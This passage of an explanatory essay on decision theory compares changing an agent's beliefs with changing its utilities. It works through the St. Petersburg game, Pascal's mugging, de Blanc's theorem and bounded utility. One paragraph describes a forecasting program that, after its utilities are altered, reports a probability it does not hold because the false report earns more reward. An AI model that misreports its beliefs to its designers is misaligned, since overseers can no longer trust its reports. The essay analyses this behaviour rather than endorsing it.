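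Demski's example has two equally likely worlds and a traveller who may go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. Demski rotates the picture by 30 degrees, but subtracting half the second number from the first is a simpler change of the same kind.

| Event | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
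|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, goes left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left World, goes right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right World, goes left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right World, goes right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

Going left originally had a utility of 0.25 and going right had −0.25. The new utilities are 0.29 and −0.22, so the traveller still goes left. The change makes good events better but less probable, and these effects cancel. A commenter noticed the same pattern in Demski's rotation, where the agent becomes more fond of risk and more pessimistic at the same time.

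The new beliefs are strange, though. The traveller used to think Left World equally likely whichever way he went. Now he gives it a probability of 29% if he goes left and 67% if he goes right, as if his own choice were evidence about where he is. Several readers objected. Demski agreed that this was odd but said that it follows from the theory's axioms, and that using axioms like Savage's, which rule it out, is cheating. Another reader preferred to derive the laws of probability from conditions on reasonable belief before bringing in utility. That seems to me the better answer, because nobody has to infer a forecaster's beliefs from preferences alone.

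*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions two additions to the theory that make the probabilities unique again. One is to treat the agent's judgements about which of two events is likelier as separate evidence. The other is to assume that utilities have no limit in either direction. In the example, each new probability is the old one times (1 − half the old utility), so an event with a utility above 2 would get a negative probability. With unbounded utilities, every change of this kind makes some probability negative.

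### Risk aversion as pessimism

An investor who buys bonds instead of shares may hate losing money, or he may overestimate the chance of losing it. Professional traders use this ambiguity to simplify their calculations. Instead of making an explicit allowance for risk, they often price products as if losses were more likely than they believe.

One exact version of the trade is the identity

−(1/t) log E_P[exp(−tU)] = minimum over Q of { E_Q[U] + (1/t) KL(Q,P) }.

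Here U is the payoff of an act, P is the agent's probability distribution, and E_P is the average under P. The positive number t measures risk aversion. The left side is the sure payoff that a risk-averse agent with utility −exp(−tU) would accept in place of the act. The right side describes an agent that doesn't mind risk but assumes the worst. It considers every probability distribution Q and values the act at the lowest total of the average payoff under Q plus a penalty for departing from P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q,P), measures the size of the departure. It is the average of log(Q/P) under Q, and is zero only when Q and P are the same.

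In a bet on a fair coin for a gain or loss of 1, with t = log 2 (about 0.69), the risk-averse agent believes the coin is fair and values the bet at −0.32. The pessimist gets the lowest total by putting the chance of losing at 80%. The expected payoff is then −0.60, and adding the charge of 0.28 gives the same value of −0.32.

To prove the identity, let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each probability in P by exp(−tU) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For any Q, the expression in braces equals the left side of the identity plus (1/t) KL(Q,Q*). This divergence is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the minimum is at Q* and equals the left side. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent have used this identity in their work on people who don't fully trust their own models.

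But the pessimist's probabilities depend on the act. It puts the chance of tails at 80% when it considers a bet on heads, and the chance of heads at 80% when it considers a bet on tails. No single false belief about the coin would make it turn down both bets. So the identity turns a change in utility into a cautious decision rule, which alters the agent more than editing one number in its world model would.

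### When matching repairs come apart

Armstrong preferred changing utilities because a false belief might not last. But if two agents chose alike in every possible situation, neither could be safer than the other. So his preference makes sense only if the two repairs lead to different choices in some situations.

By the matrix argument, agents with the same policy go on agreeing after new evidence, as long as they treat it in the same way. A cruder trade between probability and utility can fail as soon as evidence arrives, as a reply to the story of the two donors illustrates. Someone with a 10% chance of making $9 billion from a start-up may find it more comforting to imagine a 90% chance of $1 billion, which has the same expected value. Then she gets evidence that favours success by 2 to 1. Her real chance rises to 18%, which makes the venture worth $1.64 billion. The imaginary chance rises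 only to 95%, and it would have to be 164% to give the same expected value. She had kept the original expected value but multiplied the odds of success by 81. To keep making the right choices, she would also have to count losses 81 times as heavily relative to gains.

Even a utility change that exactly reproduces the correct behaviour works only while the false belief stays in place. The delivery program that gives ice a probability of 0.05 and a crash a utility of −205 chooses correctly because its two errors cancel. If the firm then connects it to a good forecasting service, its belief will be corrected but its utility will still be wrong, so it will behave worse. Like the program with −120, it will avoid the mountain on mild mornings when the firm would want the van to go that way.

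Asking April and Autumn what they believe would tell the two repairs apart if they answer honestly. But an agent can also choose its answer for its consequences. Suppose a program earns utility for accurate forecasts under the Brier score, and a designer has doubled all its utilities in the worlds where X holds. The program believes that X has a probability of 0.2, but a forecasting error now loses it twice as much utility when X happens. It therefore maximizes its expected utility by reporting 1/3, the same answer that a program with doubled odds would give. To get a report of 0.2, the designer has to leave the forecasting reward out of the doubling or read the world model directly.

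We can tell the donors apart without questioning them by giving them a new choice. Suppose each is offered a project with a 0.001% chance of preventing another catastrophe, equally large but unrelated to AI. Autumn funds it because she expects it to save a billion lives. April expects it to save 100,000, so the malaria charity is a better choice for her.

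## The St. Petersburg game: diminishing utility or ignored small chances

People tried both repairs on the same problem long before anyone proved that they could be equivalent. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ ducats. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected prize is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

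This sum grows past every finite number. An agent whose utility equals its money would therefore give everything it owned for one play, although half of all plays pay only 2 ducats and three-quarters pay no more than 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, denying that anything is infinitely valuable doesn't resolve the paradox, because every prize in the game is finite.

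The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli sent a version with a die to his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713. Montmort thought it was easy, but asked for more time when pressed for his solution. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin and remarked that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. Their letters appear in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). The prizes in these early versions started at 1 instead of 2, so under each repair below they are worth roughly half as much as the modern game.

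### Utility that grows more slowly than money

Cramer and Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli independently blamed the assumption that twice as much money is twice as good. Daniel's paper of 1738, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), assumes that the utility of an extra ducat is inversely proportional to the person's current wealth. Utility is then the logarithm of wealth. For a player who starts with nothing, the expected logarithm of the prize (to base 2) is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2. This is the logarithm of 4, so the player would value the game the same as a sure 4 ducats. Daniel's own answer was 2 ducats, because his version of the game had smaller prizes. Richer players would value the game more, at about 12 ducats for a player who starts with 2,000.

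Cramer tried the square root of the prize instead. The terms are then 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and so on, which add up to 2.41. A sure prize of 2.41², or about 5.83 ducats, has the same utility.

Both men had reasons for this repair that don't depend on the game. Daniel imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. The poor man and the rich man value the ticket differently even though they agree on its chances. By the standard of the 2013 argument, that is a proper reason to change a utility function, because it concerns what people prefer.

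But the repair works only for these prizes. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prize is 2^(2ⁿ) ducats, its logarithm doubles at each toss, which exactly offsets the halving of its probability.

| First head on toss | Probability | Original prize | Probability × log₂ of original prize | Larger prize | Probability × log₂ of larger prize |
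|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.5 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 0.375 | 256 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 0.25 | 65,536 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 0.156 | about 4.3 billion | 1 |

With Cramer's square-root utility, prizes of 4ⁿ make the game's expected utility infinite again. Suitable prizes do the same for any utility function without an upper limit. For each n, some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, so in a game with those prizes each possible toss adds at least 1 to the expected utility. Limiting the utility of money doesn't help if something else, such as extra years of happy life, can have unlimited utility, because the prizes can be years instead of money.

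A bounded utility function avoids this problem. Cramer proposed one before he tried the square root. He assumed that any amount above 2²⁴ coins, about 17 million, would give him no more pleasure than 2²⁴ would. With the modern prizes, each of the first 24 tosses then adds 1 and all the later ones together add 1, so the game is worth 25. But he admitted that the assumption wasn't quite right, since 100 million coins would please him more than 10 million, though not ten times as much.

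### Counting small chances as nothing

Nicolaus thought both men were wrong about why people refuse to play. In his view, someone who won't pay 20 coins refuses because he is almost sure to lose money, not because he would have little use for a second hundred million. He had already proposed in 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however large the prize.

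Nicolaus had to say how small a chance must be before people ignore it. He saw that any limit would be arbitrary, since it makes no sense to dismiss a chance of 1 in 100 while taking one of 1 in 99 seriously. He therefore worked backwards from people's behaviour. In the early version of the game, a man who refuses to pay 20 coins must regard prizes of 32 coins or more as impossible. Their combined probability is 1/32, so he must treat any chance of 1/32 or less as zero. That leaves only the first four prizes, and the game is worth 2 coins. (In 1732 Nicolaus also kept the fifth prize and got 2½.) But because Nicolaus deduced the threshold from the man's refusal, it can't also explain why the man refuses.

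Cramer replied that his own method was more practical. He said he could find out how much wealth would satisfy him just by consulting himself, but he could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon looked for that point in mortality tables. His 1777 essay appears in English in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca's *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (2010). His tables put the odds that a man of 56 would survive the next day at 10,189 to 1. Healthy men of that age don't worry about dying within 24 hours, even though people fear nothing more than death, so Buffon concluded that a chance below 1 in 10,000 should count as zero. Daniel Bernoulli objected that the tables include people who are already ill and do worry, and suggested 1 in 100,000 instead.

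With Buffon's original threshold, the modern game is worth 13, because the thirteenth prize has a probability of 1/8,192 and the fourteenth only 1/16,384. Buffon did not do this calculation. For the game, he raised the threshold to 1 in 1,000, arguing that no other hope or fear is as intense as the fear of death. He then kept ten prizes, although the tenth has a probability of 1/1,024, just below that threshold, and got 5 écus in the early version.

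Buffon already had that answer from an experiment in which a child played the game 2,048 times and won 10,057 écus, an average of 4.91 per game. This result doesn't confirm the threshold, because the average tends to rise with the number of plays. Buffon calculated that it would be about 4 for 256 plays and almost 10 for 1,048,576. He dismissed the second figure because so many plays would take 13 years at six hours a day.

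### Splitting chances and adding them up

A rule that ignores every outcome below a probability threshold gives different answers depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose the coin falls on a table with 10,000 equal squares, and we record where it lands on the first toss. The chance that the first toss lands heads in a particular square is 1/20,000. Every outcome is now below Buffon's threshold, so the rule makes the game worthless, although it can't pay less than 2 ducats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection with a shuffled pack of cards, which has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, one of which is bound to occur.

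Someone who ignores small chances might reply that outcomes with the same prize should count as one, but they could still value a better ticket less than a worse one. Suppose a ticket gives a 1-in-5,000 chance of a million ducats, so they value it at 200 ducats. The organiser improves it so that the winner receives 1,000,000, 1,000,001 or 1,000,002 ducats with equal probability. Each prize now has a 1-in-15,000 chance, so they ignore all three and value the better ticket at nothing.

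In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), the philosopher Petra Kosonen examines several more careful versions. One of them, tail discounting, applies the threshold to the combined chance of getting a given outcome or a better one, and to the combined chance of getting that outcome or a worse one. The chance of winning at least a million is still 1 in 5,000, so the improved ticket keeps most of its value. In the St. Petersburg game, tail discounting keeps fourteen prizes instead of thirteen.

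Small chances also add up. If half a million machines each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of exploding today, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. An owner who ignores each of these chances will not prepare for an explosion. The man of 56 in Buffon's own example has a 3.5% chance of dying within a year and, even if his daily risk never rose with age, a 30% chance of dying within ten. If he ignored the daily risk and could buy life insurance only one day at a time, he would never buy any.

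Buffon considered a related objection. When a friend leaves a large sum with us, we write a note recording it the same day, as though we might die overnight. He replied that we do this for the owner's peace of mind, not because we fear death. But the note can reassure only an owner who thinks there is some chance we'll die.

The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith revived the idea in 2014 with a more flexible threshold. He argues that for any lottery in any decision, the agent may ignore outcomes whose probability is below some positive threshold. The threshold can vary between lotteries, so the owner of the half-million machines can use a much lower one. Smith's argument is that no norm can require infinite precision. We already ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and any practical version of that norm has to allow a margin of error around zero.

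Smith's principle permits agents to ignore small chances but doesn't require them to, so an agent can consider every outcome of the St. Petersburg game and pay a fortune to play without violating it. Yoaav Isaacs showed in 2016 that an agent who follows both this principle and another that Smith accepts will sometimes take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

### The devil's tickets

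*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a problem that affects both repairs. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

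If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it implies this kind of conclusion, that any sure thing is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. A *timid* theory sometimes lets an agent refuse a slightly greater risk, however much larger the prize. They prove that every theory of the value of gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive, and they find all three unattractive.

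A bounded utility function makes the woman timid. Suppose her utility for y more years is y/(y + 100), which never reaches 1. She makes five trades and stops with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. She would refuse the sixth trade however many years it offered, because it would lower her expected utility even if the prize had a utility of 1.

Now suppose that her utility equals the number of years, and that she ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. She makes 9,205 trades and refuses the next one, whatever the devil offers. By then her ticket has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, so she has become timid far too late and will almost certainly die that night. A threshold of 1 in 2 would stop her after 692 trades, with roughly an even chance of survival, but it would also make her ignore a 49% chance of anything else.

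### Whether the beliefs change

The coin in the St. Petersburg game is fair by stipulation, so the probabilities are known exactly. A repair that actually changed the agent's beliefs would make them false. Suppose an agent uses Buffon's 1-in-10,000 threshold and actually believes that only the first thirteen prizes are possible. If the first twelve tosses come up tails, it will be certain that the thirteenth will be heads and will bet any amount on heads at any odds, even though the chance is still one half. Buffon warned card players against this mistake, telling them that a card that has won three times is no less likely to win a fourth.

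Modern defenders of the idea mostly don't change the agent's beliefs. Beckstead and Thomas call the view that Smith and Bradley Monton defend "Nicolausian discounting", after Nicolaus. Smith's principle is about which outcomes an agent must consider "in coming to a fully rational decision". He does raise the remaining probabilities so that they still add up to 1. With thirteen prizes left and a proportional increase, the chance of heads on the first toss would become 0.50006. This looks like a change of belief, but his threshold can vary between lotteries, so the same run of tails may count as impossible in one decision and have its true probability in another. An agent with a single belief about the coin could not hold both probabilities. Kosonen likewise describes ignoring tiny probabilities "in practical decision-making", and treats assigning them zero probability as a separate alternative.

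The philosopher Lara Buchak changes the weight that probabilities receive without setting any of them to zero. In the version of her theory that squares probabilities, the agent values a gamble by starting with the smallest prize, which is certain, and adding each increase in the prize multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that far. The St. Petersburg game is then worth 2 + ¼ × 2 + 1/16 × 4 + … = 3. The agent still puts the chance of reaching the third toss at ¼. This repair also fails with larger prizes, since with prizes of 4ⁿ each increase adds 3 and the total is infinite. Buchak therefore also needs to ignore probabilities below some point.

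An agent who ignores small chances but keeps her beliefs unchanged can make trades that are certain to lose her money. Suppose a woman ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. She values a ticket with a 1-in-8,000 chance of a million ducats at 125 ducats, so she prefers it to 50 ducats for sure. A coin toss will decide whether she gets this ticket or nothing. Her overall chance of the million is 1 in 16,000, which she ignores, so she pays a ducat to make the prize of the toss 50 ducats instead of the ticket. If she wins the toss, she pays another ducat to exchange the 50 for the ticket. She ends up with what she would have had without trading, minus 2 ducats if she won the toss or 1 if she lost.

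This kind of trap is called a *money pump*, and it works here because the woman violates the independence axiom. She could avoid it by planning ahead and sticking to her plan. Kosonen considers several such ways to avoid the trap but still calls it a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities.

The woman who ignores small chances only when she decides trades in a circle, even though her beliefs are accurate. Someone who really believed that she couldn't win the million would choose consistently. She would rule out the win both before and after the toss, so she wouldn't pay to get the ticket back. But her belief would be false, and it would lead her to sell a chance worth 62.50 ducats for a penny.

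### A bank that may not pay

The 2013 argument is easiest to make for a fair coin, because nobody can defend changing the coin's probabilities as a more accurate description of the world. But the same standard of accuracy applies to changes in utility. Replacing money with its logarithm corrects a poor account of what people prefer. When the prizes are stated in utility, as in the modern version of the game, that correction has already been made. Capping utility just to make the sum converge is then no more honest than misdescribing the coin. A person whose preferences really are unbounded, and who still doesn't want to play, has reason to doubt the rule of maximizing expected utility. The median rule values the game at 4 no matter how big the larger prizes are, but it has the faults already described.

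A real player must also consider whether the prize will be paid. In Buffon's version the game ended at the first tails, and he observed that a player who threw 29 heads before it would be owed more than 500 million écus, perhaps as much money as there was in France. If nobody could pay any of the later prizes, the first thirty would give the game an expected value of 15 écus. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote more bluntly that anyone who offers the game is a liar. Lowering the agent's probability of being paid changes its beliefs rather than its utility function, and the change is justified because it makes those beliefs more accurate.

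The philosophers Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson pointed out that if an agent with unbounded utility gives any positive probability to the bank's keeping its promise in full, the game's expected utility is still infinite. A chance of one in a billion only reduces each term in the sum from 1 to 0.000000001, and infinitely many such terms still add up to infinity. The sum converges only if the agent is certain that the bank will default above some amount, or if the probability it gives to being paid shrinks fast enough as the prize grows.

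## Pascal's mugging: a prior that shrinks with the stakes, or a bounded utility function

The St. Petersburg game requires a bank that promises endlessly growing prizes. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a similar problem, *Pascal's Mugging*, that requires only one promise. A stranger in the street asks you for five dollars. He says that he comes from outside the computer simulation we live in, and that unless you pay, he will use his powers out there to kill an enormous number of simulated people. In Yudkowsky's 2013 version, he offers to save them instead. He is almost certainly lying, but he can name any number of people. If the number is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to make paying worthwhile.

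The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Yudkowsky thinks that wager is easy to answer, because for every god who rewards belief we can imagine another who punishes it, and infinite rewards are all the same size. The mugger's number is finite, so the chance that paying him saves people and the chance that it kills them cancel only if they match exactly. If the first is 10⁻⁵⁰ and the second is smaller by one part in a trillion, the difference is 10⁻⁶², and the mugger can easily name a number large enough to make that difference matter.

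### Short descriptions of huge numbers

An obvious defence is that the mugger's story is complicated, and a complexity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of information needed to specify it. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky allows that this might deal with a mugger who promised to save only 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Specifying the laws of the outer universe and the mugger's reasons for making the offer could well take more than 332 bits. Since 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the expected number of lives saved would then be less than one.

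The mugger can reply by offering a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. Cancelling that offer would take a complexity penalty of more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits, yet the number has a very short description. Yudkowsky's favourite examples use an arrow notation in which 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes. A short program can compute 3↑↑↑3, so a hypothesis about that many people loses little probability for its complexity.

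A large payoff isn't enough to cause this problem. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's retelling, the mugger offers 10¹⁸ days of happiness, and Yudkowsky says he would give the mugger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of keeping his promise. Yudkowsky also complains that people use the phrase "Pascal's mugging" for any charity with high stakes, even when its chance of success isn't small.

Refusing to listen to muggers doesn't help either, because an agent with a complexity prior considers hypotheses whether or not anyone mentions them. Suppose the *n*th hypothesis in a list takes *n* bits to describe, has prior probability 2^(−n), and puts 2^(2ⁿ) lives at stake. The first five hypotheses contribute 2, 4, 32, 4,096 and about 134 million expected lives, and the contributions keep growing. The same prior works well for predicting what the agent will see, because no hypothesis can give an observation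 a probability above 1, whereas utilities here have no upper limit.

### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the problem is general. In his model, the agent feeds a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far. The theorem has three conditions:

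1. The agent gives each of those hypotheses a positive probability.
2. Some computable function of a hypothesis's program provides a positive lower bound on its probability. (The probabilities themselves needn't be computable.)
3. The agent's utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value never falls below some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the sum that should give the expected utility of any untried input does not converge.

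The proof uses a function B that exceeds every computable function infinitely often. With all programs listed in order, B(*j*) is the largest output that any of the first *j* gives for the input in question, leaving out programs that never finish. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed and then returns an output whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the record. By the second condition, the probabilities of these hypotheses can't shrink faster than some computable function. Infinitely many of the hypotheses therefore have a utility so large that its product with the probability is at least 1 in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

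Expected utilities always converge when the utility function is bounded, so for an agent with this kind of prior, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. Unbounded functions therefore fail to converge even if they grow very slowly. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of the number of lives saved has the same problem as one that counts every life equally, though a mugger has to promise it a larger number.

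*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. If its utility is computably unbounded above, every policy has an infinite or undefined expected utility, however much the agent has already learned. De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions, as a person cares about their family and not just about seeing them, though the problem might return in another form. It could have an uncomputable utility function, since some of these are unbounded and still give finite expectations. It could consider fewer hypotheses, which is the only one of the four options that changes its beliefs. Or it could have a bounded utility function, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest approach.

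### Hanson's leverage penalty

In 2013 Yudkowsky defended a different change to the agent's beliefs, which he called a leverage penalty. It keeps every hypothesis but lowers the probability of those in which the agent controls the fate of many people. The idea came from the economist Robin Hanson, who reasoned that very few people can be in a unique position to affect a great many others. If N people exist and each person's fate depends on at most ten people, the chance that someone chosen at random controls the fate of all N is on the order of 1/N.

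For a universe like ours, the penalty is severe, but evidence can overcome it. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within reach could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that whether they do depends on the 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. Allowing for ten such turning points in each fate, he puts the prior probability of being in this position at 10¹¹ × 10 / 10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸. Offsetting a prior that low takes about 226 bits of evidence. Our eyes send the brain around a megabit per second, and what we see looking round a room is far more likely if we are on Earth than if we are one of the future's other inhabitants. So nobody has to conclude from the penalty that they are deluded about living on Earth.

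Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex, however, would take about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, more than a person's senses could ever deliver. In Yudkowsky's story, the man therefore still refuses to pay after the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. Even the chance that the man's own neurons rearranged themselves at random to produce the whole scene is greater than one in a googolplex. The man, who is the "Muggle" of the title, works at a physics institute. There he later rejects a colleague's simple equations for dark energy, which fit all the telescope data, because they imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people.

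Yudkowsky then noticed that the penalty needn't lead to this behaviour. Suppose the mugger promises to save N lives, and the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying. The probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N. Multiplying by N lives gives a billion expected lives, so the man should hand over the five dollars. Because N cancels, a mugger with the same evidence gains nothing by naming a larger number.

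The man's behaviour is sensible, but his belief is still peculiar, because he pays while maintaining that the mugger is lying, and no evidence could make him less confident of that. Yudkowsky called the reasoning "overly clever" and preferred to say that he would rethink his prior after such a sight.

### Why complexity has to count as well

The leverage penalty alone doesn't stop the agent from paying the mugger. If the probability of saving N lives is exactly 1/N, paying five dollars saves one life in expectation, which is already a very good price. Yudkowsky has the victim haggle, offering a penny for N/500 lives. The probability of saving that many is 500/N, so a penny now saves one life in expectation. The agent would accept the same deal from anyone who named a large number.

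The sums don't converge either. If there is a 1/N chance of saving N lives, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1, and so on, each possibility adds one expected life to the total. (These can't all be the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses, because 1/N + 1/(N + 1) + … eventually exceeds 1.) Combining the two penalties solves this. The table gives the expected lives that each hypothesis in the earlier list contributes under each kind of prior.

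| Bits | Lives at stake | Complexity penalty only | Leverage penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 256 | 32 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | about 134 million | 1 | 0.03125 |

The last column adds up to 1. A prior of this kind avoids de Blanc's theorem by violating its second condition, because no positive computable function bounds the probabilities from below. If one did, the theorem would apply and the sum would diverge.

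### Bounding the utility function

An agent with a bounded utility function can keep an ordinary complexity prior. For example, it might value saving N lives at N/(N + 10¹⁰), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If five dollars would otherwise save a thousandth of a life, the money is worth about 10⁻¹³ to this agent. The mugger can't offer anything worth more than 1, so the agent pays only if it thinks the chance that he is honest is more than about 10⁻¹³.

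Suppose the agent with the bounded utility function starts by giving the mugger a chance of 10⁻²⁰ of telling the truth, and so refuses whatever number he names. When the sky opens, the billion-to-one evidence raises the probability to 10⁻¹¹, and the agent pays. It responds to the evidence as readily as the agent with the leverage penalty, and it doesn't have to claim that the mugger is certainly lying.

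This is a good reason to like bounded utilities, but by the 2013 standard it isn't enough to justify adopting them, because it isn't evidence about what anyone prefers. Several writers have offered such evidence. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes an argument by Robert Aumann. If utilities had no upper limit, then for any chance of winning, however tiny, there would be a prize so good that you should give up a long and happy life for that chance of getting it, even if losing meant something much worse, such as death. Aumann found this unbelievable. The same paper points out that his argument doesn't apply to a theory in which a long and happy life already has infinite utility and nothing is better.

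In a 2017 LessWrong post criticising both linear utility and the leverage penalty, Alex Mennen described a gamble without tiny probabilities. Humanity can either have a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people for certain, or take a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. Someone who values each life equally should think the gamble ten times better, but Mennen expects nearly everyone to refuse it. That is strong evidence against counting lives linearly, but it doesn't show that utility is bounded, since someone who valued population by its logarithm, which has no upper limit, would refuse too.

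Mennen bases his argument for a bound on the mugging itself. People refuse to pay however large the number, and an agent's utility has an upper limit exactly when some chance is too small to be worth five dollars, whatever the prize. He concludes that Yudkowsky's unease about paying for a 10⁹/N chance of saving N lives reveals a bounded utility function. But unease about such a strange case seems weak evidence, and Yudkowsky may have been uneasy about the probability instead.

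A more recent defence relies on introspection. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post of October 2025, describes an attempt to imagine an ideal world and keep improving it. The improvements seemed to approach an optimum, whether they added more happy people or made one person happier. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips could always add more without diminishing returns, and the post allows that other people's values may work like that. A commenter suspected that there seems to be a ceiling because we get used to good things, and doubted that suffering has a similar limit.

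### Paradoxes of unbounded utility

Mathematical arguments for bounded utility don't depend on introspection. Savage's axioms imply that utilities are bounded. One of them is that if you prefer one act to every possible outcome of another, you shouldn't prefer the second act overall.

Two St. Petersburg tickets pay their prizes in utility. The second uses a different coin and pays one unit more at every stage, so it should be better. But the first has infinite expected utility, so it is better than any prize the second could pay. By the axiom, a ticket can't be better than something that beats every prize it could pay, so the second ticket can't be better than the first. Bounded utilities rule out such tickets. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't imply a bound, but it guarantees that expected utility represents an agent's preferences only for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

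The philosopher Vann McGee showed that an agent with unbounded utility can accept a series of bets that are each favourable but together guarantee a loss. Here is a simple example, based on which toss of a fair coin first lands heads.

| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first head is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 if it is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | 1/8 |
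| 3 | 10 if it is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 22 if it is on toss 4 | 45 if it is on toss 5 | 1/32 |

The series continues in the same way. If the first head comes on toss 3, the agent wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third. Whichever toss gives the first head, the agent loses 1 overall. The stakes roughly double each time, so with a bounded utility function the series has to stop. The gain on the last bet then has no later loss to cancel it.

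McGee admitted that nobody has time to accept infinitely many bets, but thought it would be odd if people were rational only because they make finitely many choices. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compared the paradox to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which we can group into pairs that each make +1 or, after the first term, into pairs that each make −1. Mathematicians accept that some series have no sum, rather than concluding that there must be a largest integer. This comparison is a fair reply to the claim that the paradox proves our preferences are bounded, but an agent that must choose still needs some way to compare its options.

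In *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, MichaelStJules (2022) suggests that the agent should bind itself in advance. Someone who plays the St. Petersburg game for utility will always win a finite prize, and will then want to pay a fee to exchange it for a new ticket with infinite expected utility. If they commit beforehand to keeping whatever they win, they avoid paying repeated fees. Similarly, a hitchhiker stranded in the desert does better if he can bind himself to pay the driver who rescues him. MichaelStJules still considers bounded utility functions safer and cleaner.

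In the comments, a reader objected that Savage's axioms require preferences over every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including physically impossible ones. MichaelStJules withdrew his description of the axioms as fairly weak, but added that we could be wrong about physics, so what we call impossible is usually just very improbable.

### Christiano's impossibility results

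In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano derived a contradiction without assuming a utility function. He assumes there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last in this sense: the first prize is better than the starting point ("nothing"), an even chance of the second prize or nothing is better than the first prize for certain, an even chance of the third or nothing is better than the second for certain, and so on. He also assumes *dominance*, the principle that improving every part of a gamble improves the gamble.

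Now take a lottery with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of the first prize, a 1/8 chance of the second, and so on. This is equivalent to a 1/2 chance of a gamble that gives the first prize or nothing with equal probability, a 1/4 chance of the same gamble for the second prize, a 1/8 chance of the same gamble for the third, and so on. The first gamble is better than nothing, the second is better than the first prize, the third is better than the second prize, and so on. By dominance, the lottery is better than one with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of the first prize, a 1/8 chance of the second, and so on. That is the original lottery, so it is better than itself.

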